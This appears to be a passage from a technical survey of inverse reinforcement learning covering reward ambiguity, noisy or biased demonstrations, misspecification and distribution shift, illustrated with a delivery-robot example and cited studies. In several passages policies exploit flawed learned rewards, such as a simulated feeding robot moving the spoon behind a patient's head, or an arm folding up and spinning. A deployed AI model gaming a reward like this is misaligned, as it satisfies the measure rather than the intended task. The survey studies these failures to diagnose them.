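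Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same result. Environments that are almost the same may pass this test but give very inaccurate estimates. If the second town matched the first except that each turn led to the wrong place one time in a hundred, the odds there would give 0.98d + c. An error of 0.01 in each measurement could then change the estimate of d by 1.

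If the expert takes the best route, a second environment narrows the range of possible weights. In the two-route town above, the expert's choice of the route (0.4, 1) shows that w₂/w₁ is at least 0.6, which rules out the weights (0.4, 0.2).

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), the learner chooses where the expert demonstrates. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then picks the environment where demonstrations would add the most information, because the best policy there depends heavily on still-uncertain parts of the reward. After this first phase, the learner's largest shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n with n rounds of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In other environments, some error may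 remain, because the best policy can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

In tests with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up performed as well with 20 demonstrations as simple cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally valuable.

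Villin and colleagues also trained learners on varied sets of random environments and measured their largest shortfall over 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the largest shortfall was 0.13 for active choice without the warm-up, 0.20 for cycling and 0.24 for a reward learned in one environment. Behaviour cloning from one environment did better than that last reward, at 0.20, so learning a reward did not by itself make the behaviour transfer better. The method has so far been tested only with linear rewards in small environments, and it assumes a soft-optimal expert with a known β.

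Inferring a person's values from a learned reward requires even more caution. Even under ideal conditions, these methods leave an unknown constant in the reward, so we can learn that the expert prefers one outcome to another but not whether either is good. The scale depends on β, and a wrong model of how the expert chooses can distort all the other numbers.

### A reward that depends only on the state

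Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove shaping without a second environment. Their method, AIRL, uses a discriminator of the form

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, and g and h are neural networks. The designer keeps g as the reward, while h is meant to absorb the shaping. The learner trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so it maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

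When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and f equals the log-probability of the expert's action. If f could be any function of state and action, it would encode the expert's policy in the training environment, like the shaped reward at the junction. g doesn't depend on the action, so it cannot penalise right turns.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some other state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues point out that the theorem does not specify which actions must be available to the expert. For example, if there is only one action and its outcome is random, all the states can be linked even though the expert's behaviour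 provides no information about the reward. They show that the linking condition is necessary and sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. That reward still produced an optimal policy after the dynamics changed, while a reward that depended on actions did little better than random behaviour. In a maze where the opening moved to the other side, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal. When two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled, a policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and one transferred directly from GAIL scored −59.

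A state-only reward cannot directly penalise actions, such as those that waste energy. On a simulated running task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored only 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one.

### Retraining from scratch

The most direct test of a learned reward is to freeze it and train a new policy from a random start. Sapora and colleagues found that rewards from modern adversarial methods consistently failed this test, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. These methods improve the policy only a little under each reward, so they don't reveal what full training on the final reward would produce. Methods that fully solve each reinforcement learning problem include such a test in every round. Sapora and colleagues got better results by averaging several reward networks, occasionally resetting the policy during training and using a more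 stable loss. They also searched for a shaping term that made retraining faster.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found similar failures in rewards learned from human preferences and recommended retraining as a standard test. The original policy's performance is a poor substitute because it can mislead in either direction. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learns rewards from Arctic shipping routes. One method's own policy reached the destination on only 4 per cent of test trips, but a new policy trained on the method's frozen reward did so on 59 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for random actions. Another method predicted the ships' recorded choices best, but retraining on its reward gave unreliable results across random seeds.

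In the same study, new policies trained on a frozen GAIL discriminator reached 62 per cent of the destinations, about as many as with AIRL. The usual view, which Fu and colleagues argue for, is that the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because it outputs ½ everywhere once the learner matches the expert. But real training usually stops before the match is perfect, so the discriminator may still contain useful information.

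Retraining should also continue longer than the original run, because stronger optimisation can expose errors in the reward that a weaker learner never reached. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests this on rewards that people had corrected. Longer training improved the policy in a simulated pandemic but made it worse in a glucose-monitoring task. The paper suggests training new policies for about as long as the original ones. This avoids the problem but leaves the faulty reward in place.

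If the reward is meant for other environments, the designer should also retrain in more than one of them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward networks directly on the true rewards of simple grid worlds, and some still learned the wrong rule. One network produced a good policy after a second goal was added, even though the network's outputs were badly distorted. The paper attributed this to luck and described another change under which the policy would earn nothing.

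With linear rewards, a designer can check for ambiguity before retraining by finding all the weights that fit the demonstrations and comparing the behaviour they produce in the new environment. In the two-route town, the fast route through pedestrians has the higher reward when w₂/w₁ is between 3/7 and 0.6, and the other route does when the ratio is between 0.6 and 7/3. The original demonstrations fit both ranges, so the designer should ask the expert to demonstrate a trip in the new town before sending the robot there.

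## When the demonstrations are noisy or suboptimal

A learned reward is ambiguous even with unlimited demonstrations from a perfect expert. Real demonstrations also contain errors, and the harm these do depends on their source. Recording noise affects only the record of a trip, for instance when a sensor mismeasures the distance to pedestrians. A random slip changes the trip itself, as when an operator who meant to take route C misses the turning and ends up on A. A systematically biased operator makes the same mistake every time. A team of operators may also include a few who drive badly or have different goals.

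Collecting more trips reduces only some of these errors. If each distance reading is off by about 0.2 in a random direction, the average over 400 trips is off by about 0.01. But a sensor that always reads 0.1 too low gives feature expectations of (0.7, 0.6) after any number of trips. With slips or bad demonstrators, more trips give a more precise estimate of the faulty mixture. Bias can also keep the right behaviour out of the data entirely. If the operator wrongly believes that route A scores 0.5 on distance from pedestrians, A seems to be worth 0.75 and C only 0.7, so every recorded trip takes A.

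### What bad trips cost the learner

Suppose a fraction α of the recorded trips comes from some other behaviour and the rest from the expert. Under any reward r, the average return in the recordings is

J(recorded, r) = (1 − α) J(expert, r) + α J(other, r)

A learner that matches the recordings exactly earns the same return. Subtracting it from the expert's return gives

J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) = α [ J(expert, r) − J(other, r) ]

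The difference in brackets cannot exceed the range of returns, which is the best policy's return minus the worst policy's. A learner that matches the recordings exactly therefore loses at most α times this range, whatever the other behaviour was. If it matches them only to within ε under every candidate reward, and the true reward is one of the candidates, it can lose up to another ε.

Suppose 20 per cent of the robot's recorded trips take A and the rest take C. Under the true weights, returns range from 0.5 to 0.7, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The learner loses exactly this much, because A is one of the two worst routes.

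The bound treats any trip with a slip as a total loss, so it can greatly overstate the harm slips do. An operator who slips on 1 per cent of steps makes at least one slip on 63 per cent of 100-step trips. The bound then allows a loss of 63 per cent of the range, even if the operator corrects most slips within a step or two.

### What they do to the reward

The same recordings can damage the reward much more. If the designer looks for weights that make the recorded behaviour optimal, A and C must tie for best. A is worth w₁ and C is worth 0.7(w₁ + w₂), so a tie requires 0.3w₁ = 0.7w₂. Apart from zero, only (0.7, 0.3) and its positive multiples satisfy this and also keep B from scoring higher. With weights (0.7, 0.3), A and C are both worth 0.7. A robot trained from scratch on this reward may choose A and lose 0.2, five times the loss from matching.

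Reducing the number of bad trips doesn't correct the weights. If only one trip in a thousand took A, matching would lose 0.0002 per trip on average, but the weights would still be (0.7, 0.3). With these weights, the robot also takes the wrong route in the earlier two-route town and loses 0.2 on every trip.

If the trips split 75 per cent C, 20 per cent A and 5 per cent B, matching gives a loss of 0.05. But as with the earlier 80–10–10 expert, only the zero reward makes all three routes optimal.

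Entropy regularisation again avoids the zero reward. With β = 0.1, the frequencies of the three routes give two equations:

0.3w₁ − 0.7w₂ = 0.1 × ln(0.20/0.75) = −0.132

0.3w₂ − 0.7w₁ = 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.75) = −0.271

Their solution is about (0.57, 0.43), which makes C worth 0.71, A 0.57 and B 0.43. C still ranks first, so a robot that trains on this reward without the entropy bonus loses nothing in this town. But the weights wrongly rank A above B, because the operators' mistakes favoured A.

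### Which departures from the assumed expert are harmless

Every method assumes some relation between the expert's reward and behaviour, and misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed relation and the real one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how much misspecification three common assumptions can tolerate, given unlimited data from a single environment.

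A method can assume that the expert is optimal, soft-optimal (as in the entropy-regularised loss) or Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*/β), where Q* is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A soft-optimal expert differs in allowing for the randomness of its own later actions. The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models are the same for a single choice, such as the robot's route.

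| Assumed expert | Departures that still give the right best policies | Departures that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions remain the most frequent in every state | Only a different β |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Only a different β |

The Boltzmann result explains why the 75–20–5 recordings were harmless. A split of 40–35–25 would be too, because C would still be the most common route. If 45 per cent of trips took A and 40 per cent took C, the method would identify A as the best route. In a longer task, the best action must be the most common one in every state. An expert who drives well but habitually takes the wrong exit at one junction violates the condition there. The theorem also requires every action to have a nonzero probability, but Skalse and Abate expect most algorithms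 to work without this, by treating actions that never occur as if they were rare.

### When a small error has a large effect

The 2023 results cover only whether the learned reward gives exactly the right optimal policies or policy ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong the learned reward can be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated.

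If the class contains every possible reward, a tiny change in the expert's policy can move the learned reward by almost the maximum distance of 1. This is true for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models. For example, a nearly indifferent soft-optimal robot with β = 0.1 takes C on 34.2 per cent of trips when the weights are (0.01, 0.01) and on 32.5 per cent when they are (−0.01, −0.01). C is the best route under the first weights and the worst under the second, yet the rates differ by less than two percentage points, and the sampling error with 100 trips is nearly five points. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not solve the problem, because potential-based shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

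A slightly wrong discount factor can do similar damage. Suppose the robot can drive straight to the customer or stop at the depot first, and we change any reward function by adding 95 for driving to the depot and subtracting 100 for leaving it. An expert with a discount of 0.95 behaves as before, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. With a discount of 0.96, the same changes make the depot route worse by 1, which is as much as a delivery is worth. The demonstrations fit both rewards equally well, so an algorithm that assumes 0.96 can learn either one, and the best route may depend on which it learns.

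Skalse and Abate proved that, without restrictions on the reward, even a tiny error in the assumed discount rules out any guarantee better than a distance of 0.5. They had presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct ranking. The same limit applies to errors in the assumed dynamics. In one of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid moves either in its intended direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. Two different rewards can both average 1 for choosing right and −1 for choosing left on this grid. Without slipping, one of them rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left.

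As with transfer to a new environment, a small reward class may exclude the rewards that produce these worst cases, but the designer has to be sure the class still contains the true reward.

### Recording noise near a limit

Noise can cause large errors even with a few sensible features. Zero-mean noise averages out if the features are linear in the measurements, but not if a feature squares them or if the expert was at a physical limit. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) study such limits in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*. Inverse optimal control is the engineering counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning and usually assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

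A standard estimator looks for weights under which no small change to the recorded controls would have improved the result. If a driver is already steering as fast as the vehicle allows, the limit explains why the driver didn't steer faster. But a noisy reading almost never falls exactly on the limit, so the estimator treats the driver as unconstrained and distorts the weights to explain the behaviour.

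Rickenbach and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it and average that penalty over the possible noise. This gives a gradual transition whose width depends on the size of the noise. They compare this method with a simpler correction that treats readings beyond the limit as if they were on it. The table shows the average error in the weights for a simulated vehicle whose true weights ranged from 3 to 10. Each estimate used ten demonstrations.

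| Input noise, relative to the average input | Standard estimator | Simple correction | Averaged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

The simple correction fails when noise moves a reading from the limit to just inside it. On a mass attached to a spring, however, the simple correction did slightly better than the averaged penalty, with an error of 0.39 against 0.48 at 5 per cent noise. The averaged penalty requires the covariance of the noise. If the designer underestimates it, the transition becomes too sharp and the penalty moves back towards a hard limit. The tests assumed the correct covariance but included errors of up to 5 per cent in the assumed length of the vehicle. With 5 per cent noise, these length errors raised the averaged penalty's error from 0.25 to 0.61.

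### Giving doubtful trips less weight

If the designer can tell which demonstrations are doubtful, the simplest remedy is to give them less weight. In the 80–20 recordings, giving each A trip a tenth of the normal weight reduces A's share to 2.4 per cent and the loss from matching from 0.04 to 0.005. If the designer distrusts the wrong trips and gives A ten times the weight of C, A's share rises to 71 per cent and the loss to 0.14. Even the correct weighting doesn't fix a method that assumes an optimal expert, because A and C still have to tie unless the A trips have a weight of exactly zero.

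Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, note that methods which practise in the environment usually need an extra set of demonstrations with confidence labels, which are hard to collect. Behaviour cloning can avoid the need for labels by weighting each sample by the probability that the previous round's policy gave it. In the robot's case, one round lowers A's share from 20 per cent to 5.9 per cent, and a second lowers it to 1.5 per cent. But if 60 per cent of the trips had taken A, the same procedure would have removed C instead.

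Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama take another approach in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, by changing the discriminator's loss. Let z be the discriminator's score, positive for samples it attributes to the expert. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant, c. The function 1/(1 + eᶻ) has this property, but the usual log loss does not. Suppose a fraction α of the demonstrations is bad, and the comparison set, which should contain only bad behaviour, has a fraction ν of good behaviour in it. Then

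loss on the mixed sets = (1 − α − ν) × loss on the pure sets + (α + ν)c

As long as α + ν is below 1, the same discriminator minimises both losses, so the contamination does not mislead it.

However, in ordinary adversarial training the comparison set consists of the learner's own trips, so ν rises as the learner improves. With α = 0.2, the factor reaches zero when 80 per cent of the learner's behaviour is good, so the training signal vanishes when the learner reproduces the contaminated mixture. Tangkaratt and colleagues therefore add demonstrations that a classifier labels as bad to the comparison set. If these make up half the set and the labels are correct, ν cannot exceed 0.5, and the factor stays positive as long as fewer than half of all the demonstrations are bad. If most demonstrations are bad, the factor can become negative, and the discriminator then learns to reward the bad behaviour.

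### Repairing the recordings

Down-weighting a noisy sample also discards any useful information in it. Chen and colleagues try to recover that information with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. Their method treats states and actions separately, because different sensors usually record them.

1. Compress the states and the actions with two neural networks, and score each compressed sample by how isolated it is from its nearest neighbours.
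2. Trust the less isolated half of the states and the less isolated half of the actions.
3. On pairs in which both parts are trusted, train one diffusion model to restore a state from its action and another to restore an action from its state.
4. Estimate how noisy each distrusted part is. Keep it if the noise is slight, and otherwise restore it using the trusted part of the pair. Discard pairs in which neither part is trusted.
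5. Train a policy on the resulting data.

The compression in step 1 helps to protect rare but essential actions, such as closing a robot's gripper around an object.

In the main tests, Chen and colleagues added random noise to 20 per cent of states and actions, or 40 per cent in the robot-hand task. When a robot arm had to pick up an object, behaviour cloning succeeded 44 per cent of the time on the noisy data and 91 per cent on the repaired data. The improvement was smaller for pushing an object (68 to 80 per cent) and for rotating a block in the hand (46 to 52 per cent). With five policies each, the previous-policy weighting method reached 53 per cent on the picking task and the repair method reached 92 per cent.

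The repair depends on the kind of noise, as further results on the picking task show.

| Noise in the corrupted samples | Success without repair | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44% | 91% |
| Laplacian (more large errors) | 54% | 87% |
| Uniform | 75% | 72% |
| Gaussian, plus a constant offset | 9% | 76% |
| Uniform, plus a constant offset | 0% | 36% |
| Half Gaussian, half uniform | 18% | 82% |

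Uniform noise spreads errors evenly, so the corrupted samples look less isolated. The results with an offset are encouraging, but the offset affected only a fifth of the samples. If a sensor always read too high, all the samples would share the error, and the method would have no clean ones to learn from.

The designer also has to choose how much of the data to trust. Success on the picking task was 54 per cent with 90 per cent of the samples trusted, and it peaked at 91 per cent with half trusted. It fell to 33 per cent with 40 per cent trusted, and to 3 per cent with 30 per cent trusted. Chen and colleagues relate the peak to the assumption that at least half of the data is clean. But 80 per cent of the states and actions were clean in this test, so the drop at 40 and 30 per cent probably came from losing too much good data. At 40 per cent, the method discarded 3,760 of the 10,000 pairs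 and had far fewer trusted pairs for training the diffusion models.

The method is not meant to correct accurate recordings of bad decisions. If a fifth of the robot's trips really took route A, the method might treat them as outliers or as a normal second route, regardless of whether A was a good choice.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Rankings provide the information about quality that repair lacks. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe two well-known ranking methods, T-REX and D-REX. T-REX starts with demonstrations that someone has ranked, and looks for a reward that makes these rankings likely under the model

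P(trip j ranks above trip i) = exp(r(j)) / ( exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)) )

where r(i) is the total reward of trip i. This can produce behaviour better than any demonstration. Suppose the robot has recordings of two poor routes that score (0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), and an operator prefers the second. Among weights of length at most 1, (0.71, 0.71) make that preference most likely. Under these weights C is worth 0.99 and A and B are worth 0.71, so the robot takes C, although no one has demonstrated it. If the operator ranked the two recordings the wrong way round, the weights would change sign and the robot would choose the (0.2, 0.2) route.

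D-REX generates rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of noise to the cloned policy and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. This is reasonable if the clone is fairly good. But if every demonstration takes route A, the clone earns 0.5, while a policy noisy enough to choose at random among the three routes earns 0.57 on average. D-REX would still rank the clone higher, and the learned reward would favour speed and penalise distance from pedestrians.

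Missing comparisons can also mislead a ranking method. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions, the first of which is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two almost always take the second, and a fourth always takes the third. The rankings place each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth but do not compare those three with one another. If the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to the second action, because that action appears in two of the three comparisons. Ranking the best demonstrator above each of the two who favour the second action would correct this. But often no strict ranking exists, for instance when demonstrators are equally good overall but have different specialities.

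### Declaring how suboptimal each demonstrator is

Kim and colleagues ask for a different kind of information, which is an upper limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. The feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies

max over policies of J(π, r) − J(demonstrator k, r) ≤ εₖ for every k

With finitely many states and actions, these constraints are linear, so standard software can search the set of rewards that satisfy them. Each reward has a fixed total size, because otherwise shrinking it far enough would satisfy any limit.

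Two suboptimal operators can be enough to identify the robot's weights. Suppose the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, one operator always takes A, the other always takes B, and each gets a return at most 0.2 below the best. If C is the best route, it is worth 0.7, so A must be worth at least 0.5, which means that w₁ is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning, w₂ is at least 0.5, so both weights must be exactly 0.5. Neither A nor B can be the best route, because the other would then be more than 0.2 below it. The robot therefore learns to take C, even though neither operator took it.

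If the weights can be negative, an entropy-regularised method that pools the same recordings instead ranks C as the worst route, because nobody takes C and the method therefore makes both weights negative. A designer who knows that both weights are non-negative doesn't need the declared limits in this case. Syed and Schapire's method would also choose C, because C scores higher than the average of A and B on both features.

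The result depends heavily on the declared limits. The table shows what happens when they are wrong in the same example.

| Limit for A's operator | Limit for B's operator | Remaining weights on speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | C is best, but the weights are uncertain |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Correct weights |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | None | The contradiction reveals an error |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | A ties with C, with no sign of an error |

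Limits that are too loose leave more ambiguity, while limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward. If no reward satisfies the limits, that at least shows that something is wrong. In the last row, however, one reward does satisfy them, and it is the same wrong reward, (0.7, 0.3), that the 80–20 recordings produced.

If all the limits are valid, another demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The set shrinks if at least one remaining reward makes the new demonstrator worse than declared. Kim and colleagues also bound how far an optimal policy can fall short under any remaining reward:

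shortfall ≤ min over mixtures of demonstrators of (distance from the optimal policy + average limit)

Here the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. A mixture of demonstrators falls short of the optimal return by at most the average of their limits. Since no reward exceeds 1, switching from the mixture to the optimal policy changes the return by at most the distance. This bound is useless for the operators on A and B, who never visit C. A second theorem covers such cases if, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator meets two conditions. Its shortfall under a correct reward must be close to its limit, and switching to the wrong reward must raise the optimal policy's return by more than the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit.

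The entropy method has no comparable protection against a bad majority. In another example from Kim and colleagues, one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and the others always take the worse one. If the entropy method treats everyone as equally reliable, two bad demonstrators are enough to reverse the learned preference. Treating the bad demonstrators as less reliable only raises the number needed. They don't affect the feasible set if they are given a generous limit, because that limit excludes no reward functions. But the good demonstrator needs a strict limit, so someone has to know which demonstrator is good.

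Even a correct feasible set usually contains useless rewards, such as a constant one. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators, on average, most outperform a baseline policy known to be much worse. If the baseline were better than the demonstrators, this method would favour rewards that wrongly rank it below them.

The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the route to a goal. Each demonstrator knew only some of the portals and ignored the rest. The measure was how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

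| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

None of the specialists, who each know a single portal, is close to optimal. The feasible-set method combined their knowledge, while the entropy method learned almost nothing from additional demonstrators. Every demonstrator had the same declared limit of 0.1, and the entropy method treated them all as equally reliable, so neither method had information about which ones were better. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking method, which they say did worse than both.

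They also tested a version for neural networks, which replaces the strict constraints with penalties. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With the feasible-set method, the model scored the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name 64 per cent of the time after learning from one demonstrator, and 75 per cent after learning from all five. The entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing, because "unknown" was usually the most common answer in the pooled data. The experiment measured only scoring and did not train a policy to produce solutions.

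If no one knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on held-out data. Violations can reveal limits that contradict each other, as in the third row of the table of limits, but not a consistent mistake like the one in the last row. To detect such a mistake, the designer needs held-out data that indicate which behaviour is better.

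## When the demonstrations are unrepresentative

Even accurate recordings of an expert who makes no mistakes can lead the learner to the wrong reward if they come from an unusual sample of situations, people or options. Suppose the square is empty on quiet days, so route A scores (1, 1), while B and C score (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) as before. Under the true weights, A is worth 1 and C is worth 0.7, so the expert takes A. On market days, crowds fill the square, so A scores (1, 0) again and C is the best route.

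If the expert records only quiet days, we can't learn from the demonstrations how to trade speed against distance. Route A scores at least as well as the other routes on both features, so it is a best route under every weighting on the simplex. The table shows what a robot does if it trains on three of these weightings.

| Weights | Quiet-day route | Largest gap on quiet days | Market-day route | True loss on market days |
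|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 0 | A | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | A | 0 | C | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | A | 0 | B | 0.2 |

Adding a million more quiet-day trips would leave the performance gap at zero and the reward weights just as uncertain. Ordinary sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as trips accumulate. A single market-day trip by an optimal expert narrows w₂/w₁ to the earlier range of 3/7 to 7/3, which is enough to make the robot take C.

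### Why the gap stays small

The performance gap is an average over the situations in which the algorithm compares expert and learner. Let p(x) be how often situation x, such as a type of day, occurs in training, and q(x) how often it occurs in use. Then

gap in training = Σ p(x) gap(x), gap in use = Σ q(x) gap(x)

If the expert does at least as well as the learner in every situation under the true reward, no term is negative, and

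gap in use ≤ (largest value of q(x)/p(x)) × gap in training

When a situation occurs in use but never in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound can also be weak when the situation is rare in training. If one training day in twenty is a market day, a robot that always takes A has a largest gap of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the loop stops at once. If the operator later uses the robot only on market days, the ratio is 20, and the true gap rises from 0.01 to 0.2. Testing on held-out trips from the same mix of days would not reveal the problem, because those trips average over the same p(x).

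### Features that always move together

The data can include every value of each feature and still lack important combinations. Suppose the side street is the only route paved with brick, and the reward class has a feature for brick. A reward for brick alone makes C the best route, so the gap is zero. In a town with a brick-paved square, a robot following the same reward would go through the crowd.

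A cloned policy may rely on something that correlates with the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper's example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. This policy predicts the recorded actions well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the policy itself brakes.

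Driving results by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, show the same pattern. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one without them (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). In simulated driving, however, it covered about half the distance that the other policy did and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy.

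Performance-gap methods have some protection against misleading correlations because the learner practises. A car that never brakes soon crashes, and the next reward update can penalise the crash. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to a hopping robot's observations, GAIL overcame the confusion after about 1,500 practice episodes, but it never did better than chance on similarly altered Atari games. Practice also helps only with correlations that the learner's actions can break, and the delivery robot's driving cannot change the paving.

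Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a large pretrained policy for a real robot arm on two sets of demonstrations, each with a different camera viewpoint and a different object. When they asked for one object from the viewpoint paired with the other, the arm succeeded only 20 per cent of the time and often carried out the task that went with the viewpoint. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75 per cent and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. This policy copied actions rather than learning a reward, but a reward fitted to the original demonstrations would also have had no evidence to separate viewpoint from object.

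### When more optimisation makes the error larger

On a market day, a robot that perfectly optimises the speed-only reward earns 0.5 under the true weights, less than the 0.567 it would average by picking one of the three routes at random. Better optimisation makes the robot more likely to take the route that the learned reward overrates.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in simulated robots. They learned rewards from 52,326 comparisons between recorded trajectories, not from demonstrations alone, and trained a new policy on each frozen reward. The table compares that policy with one trained on the true reward.

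| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Learned-reward score, new policy vs true-reward policy | Success rate, new policy vs true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 vs 3.4 | 10% vs 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277 vs 124 | 60% vs 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 vs 10.3 | 1% vs 97% |

The new policies scored far higher on the learned rewards than the successful policies did, so the problem was in the rewards rather than the policy training. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward was higher for a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have been higher for a low absolute distance, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored highest. In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with success, and the trained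 arm folded up and spun.

High accuracy did not predict good behaviour, as some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but performance got worse because the policy could exploit the penalty too.

The performance-gap loop would probably correct a spinning arm, since the expert never spins and a new reward could penalise spinning. That protection ends when the designer freezes the reward and trains on it in a situation where the algorithm no longer compares the learner with the expert.

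### Information that only the expert had

Suppose half of all days are market days and the rest are quiet. The expert checks a calendar, takes A on quiet days and C on market days, and earns 0.85 on average. The robot cannot see the calendar, so its best option is to take A every day, which earns 0.75 on average. Training therefore cannot reduce the gap below 0.1.

Whether the designer notices depends on the features. If the features record each trip's actual speed and distance, the expert's feature expectations are (0.85, 0.85), and no policy available to the robot brings the largest gap over the simplex below 0.15, so a gap that stops shrinking is a useful warning. If the features record only the route, a robot that chooses between A and C with equal probability matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. The gap is zero, but the robot earns 0.725, less than it would by always taking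 A.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove that a student who imitates a teacher perfectly plays the average of what the teacher would do in all the situations that look the same to the student. In their example, one door needs a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Among the other doors, one chosen at random gives 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it, but the student doesn't know, so it learns to pick one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors, its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67, whereas entering the code would give 1.

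In the experiment, imitation earned −0.59 and ordinary reinforcement learning earned 0, because it never found the code. A method that imitates the teacher only where the teacher's actions are predictable from the student's observations, and otherwise trains on the true reward, earned 1. In inverse reinforcement learning, no true reward is available to train on.

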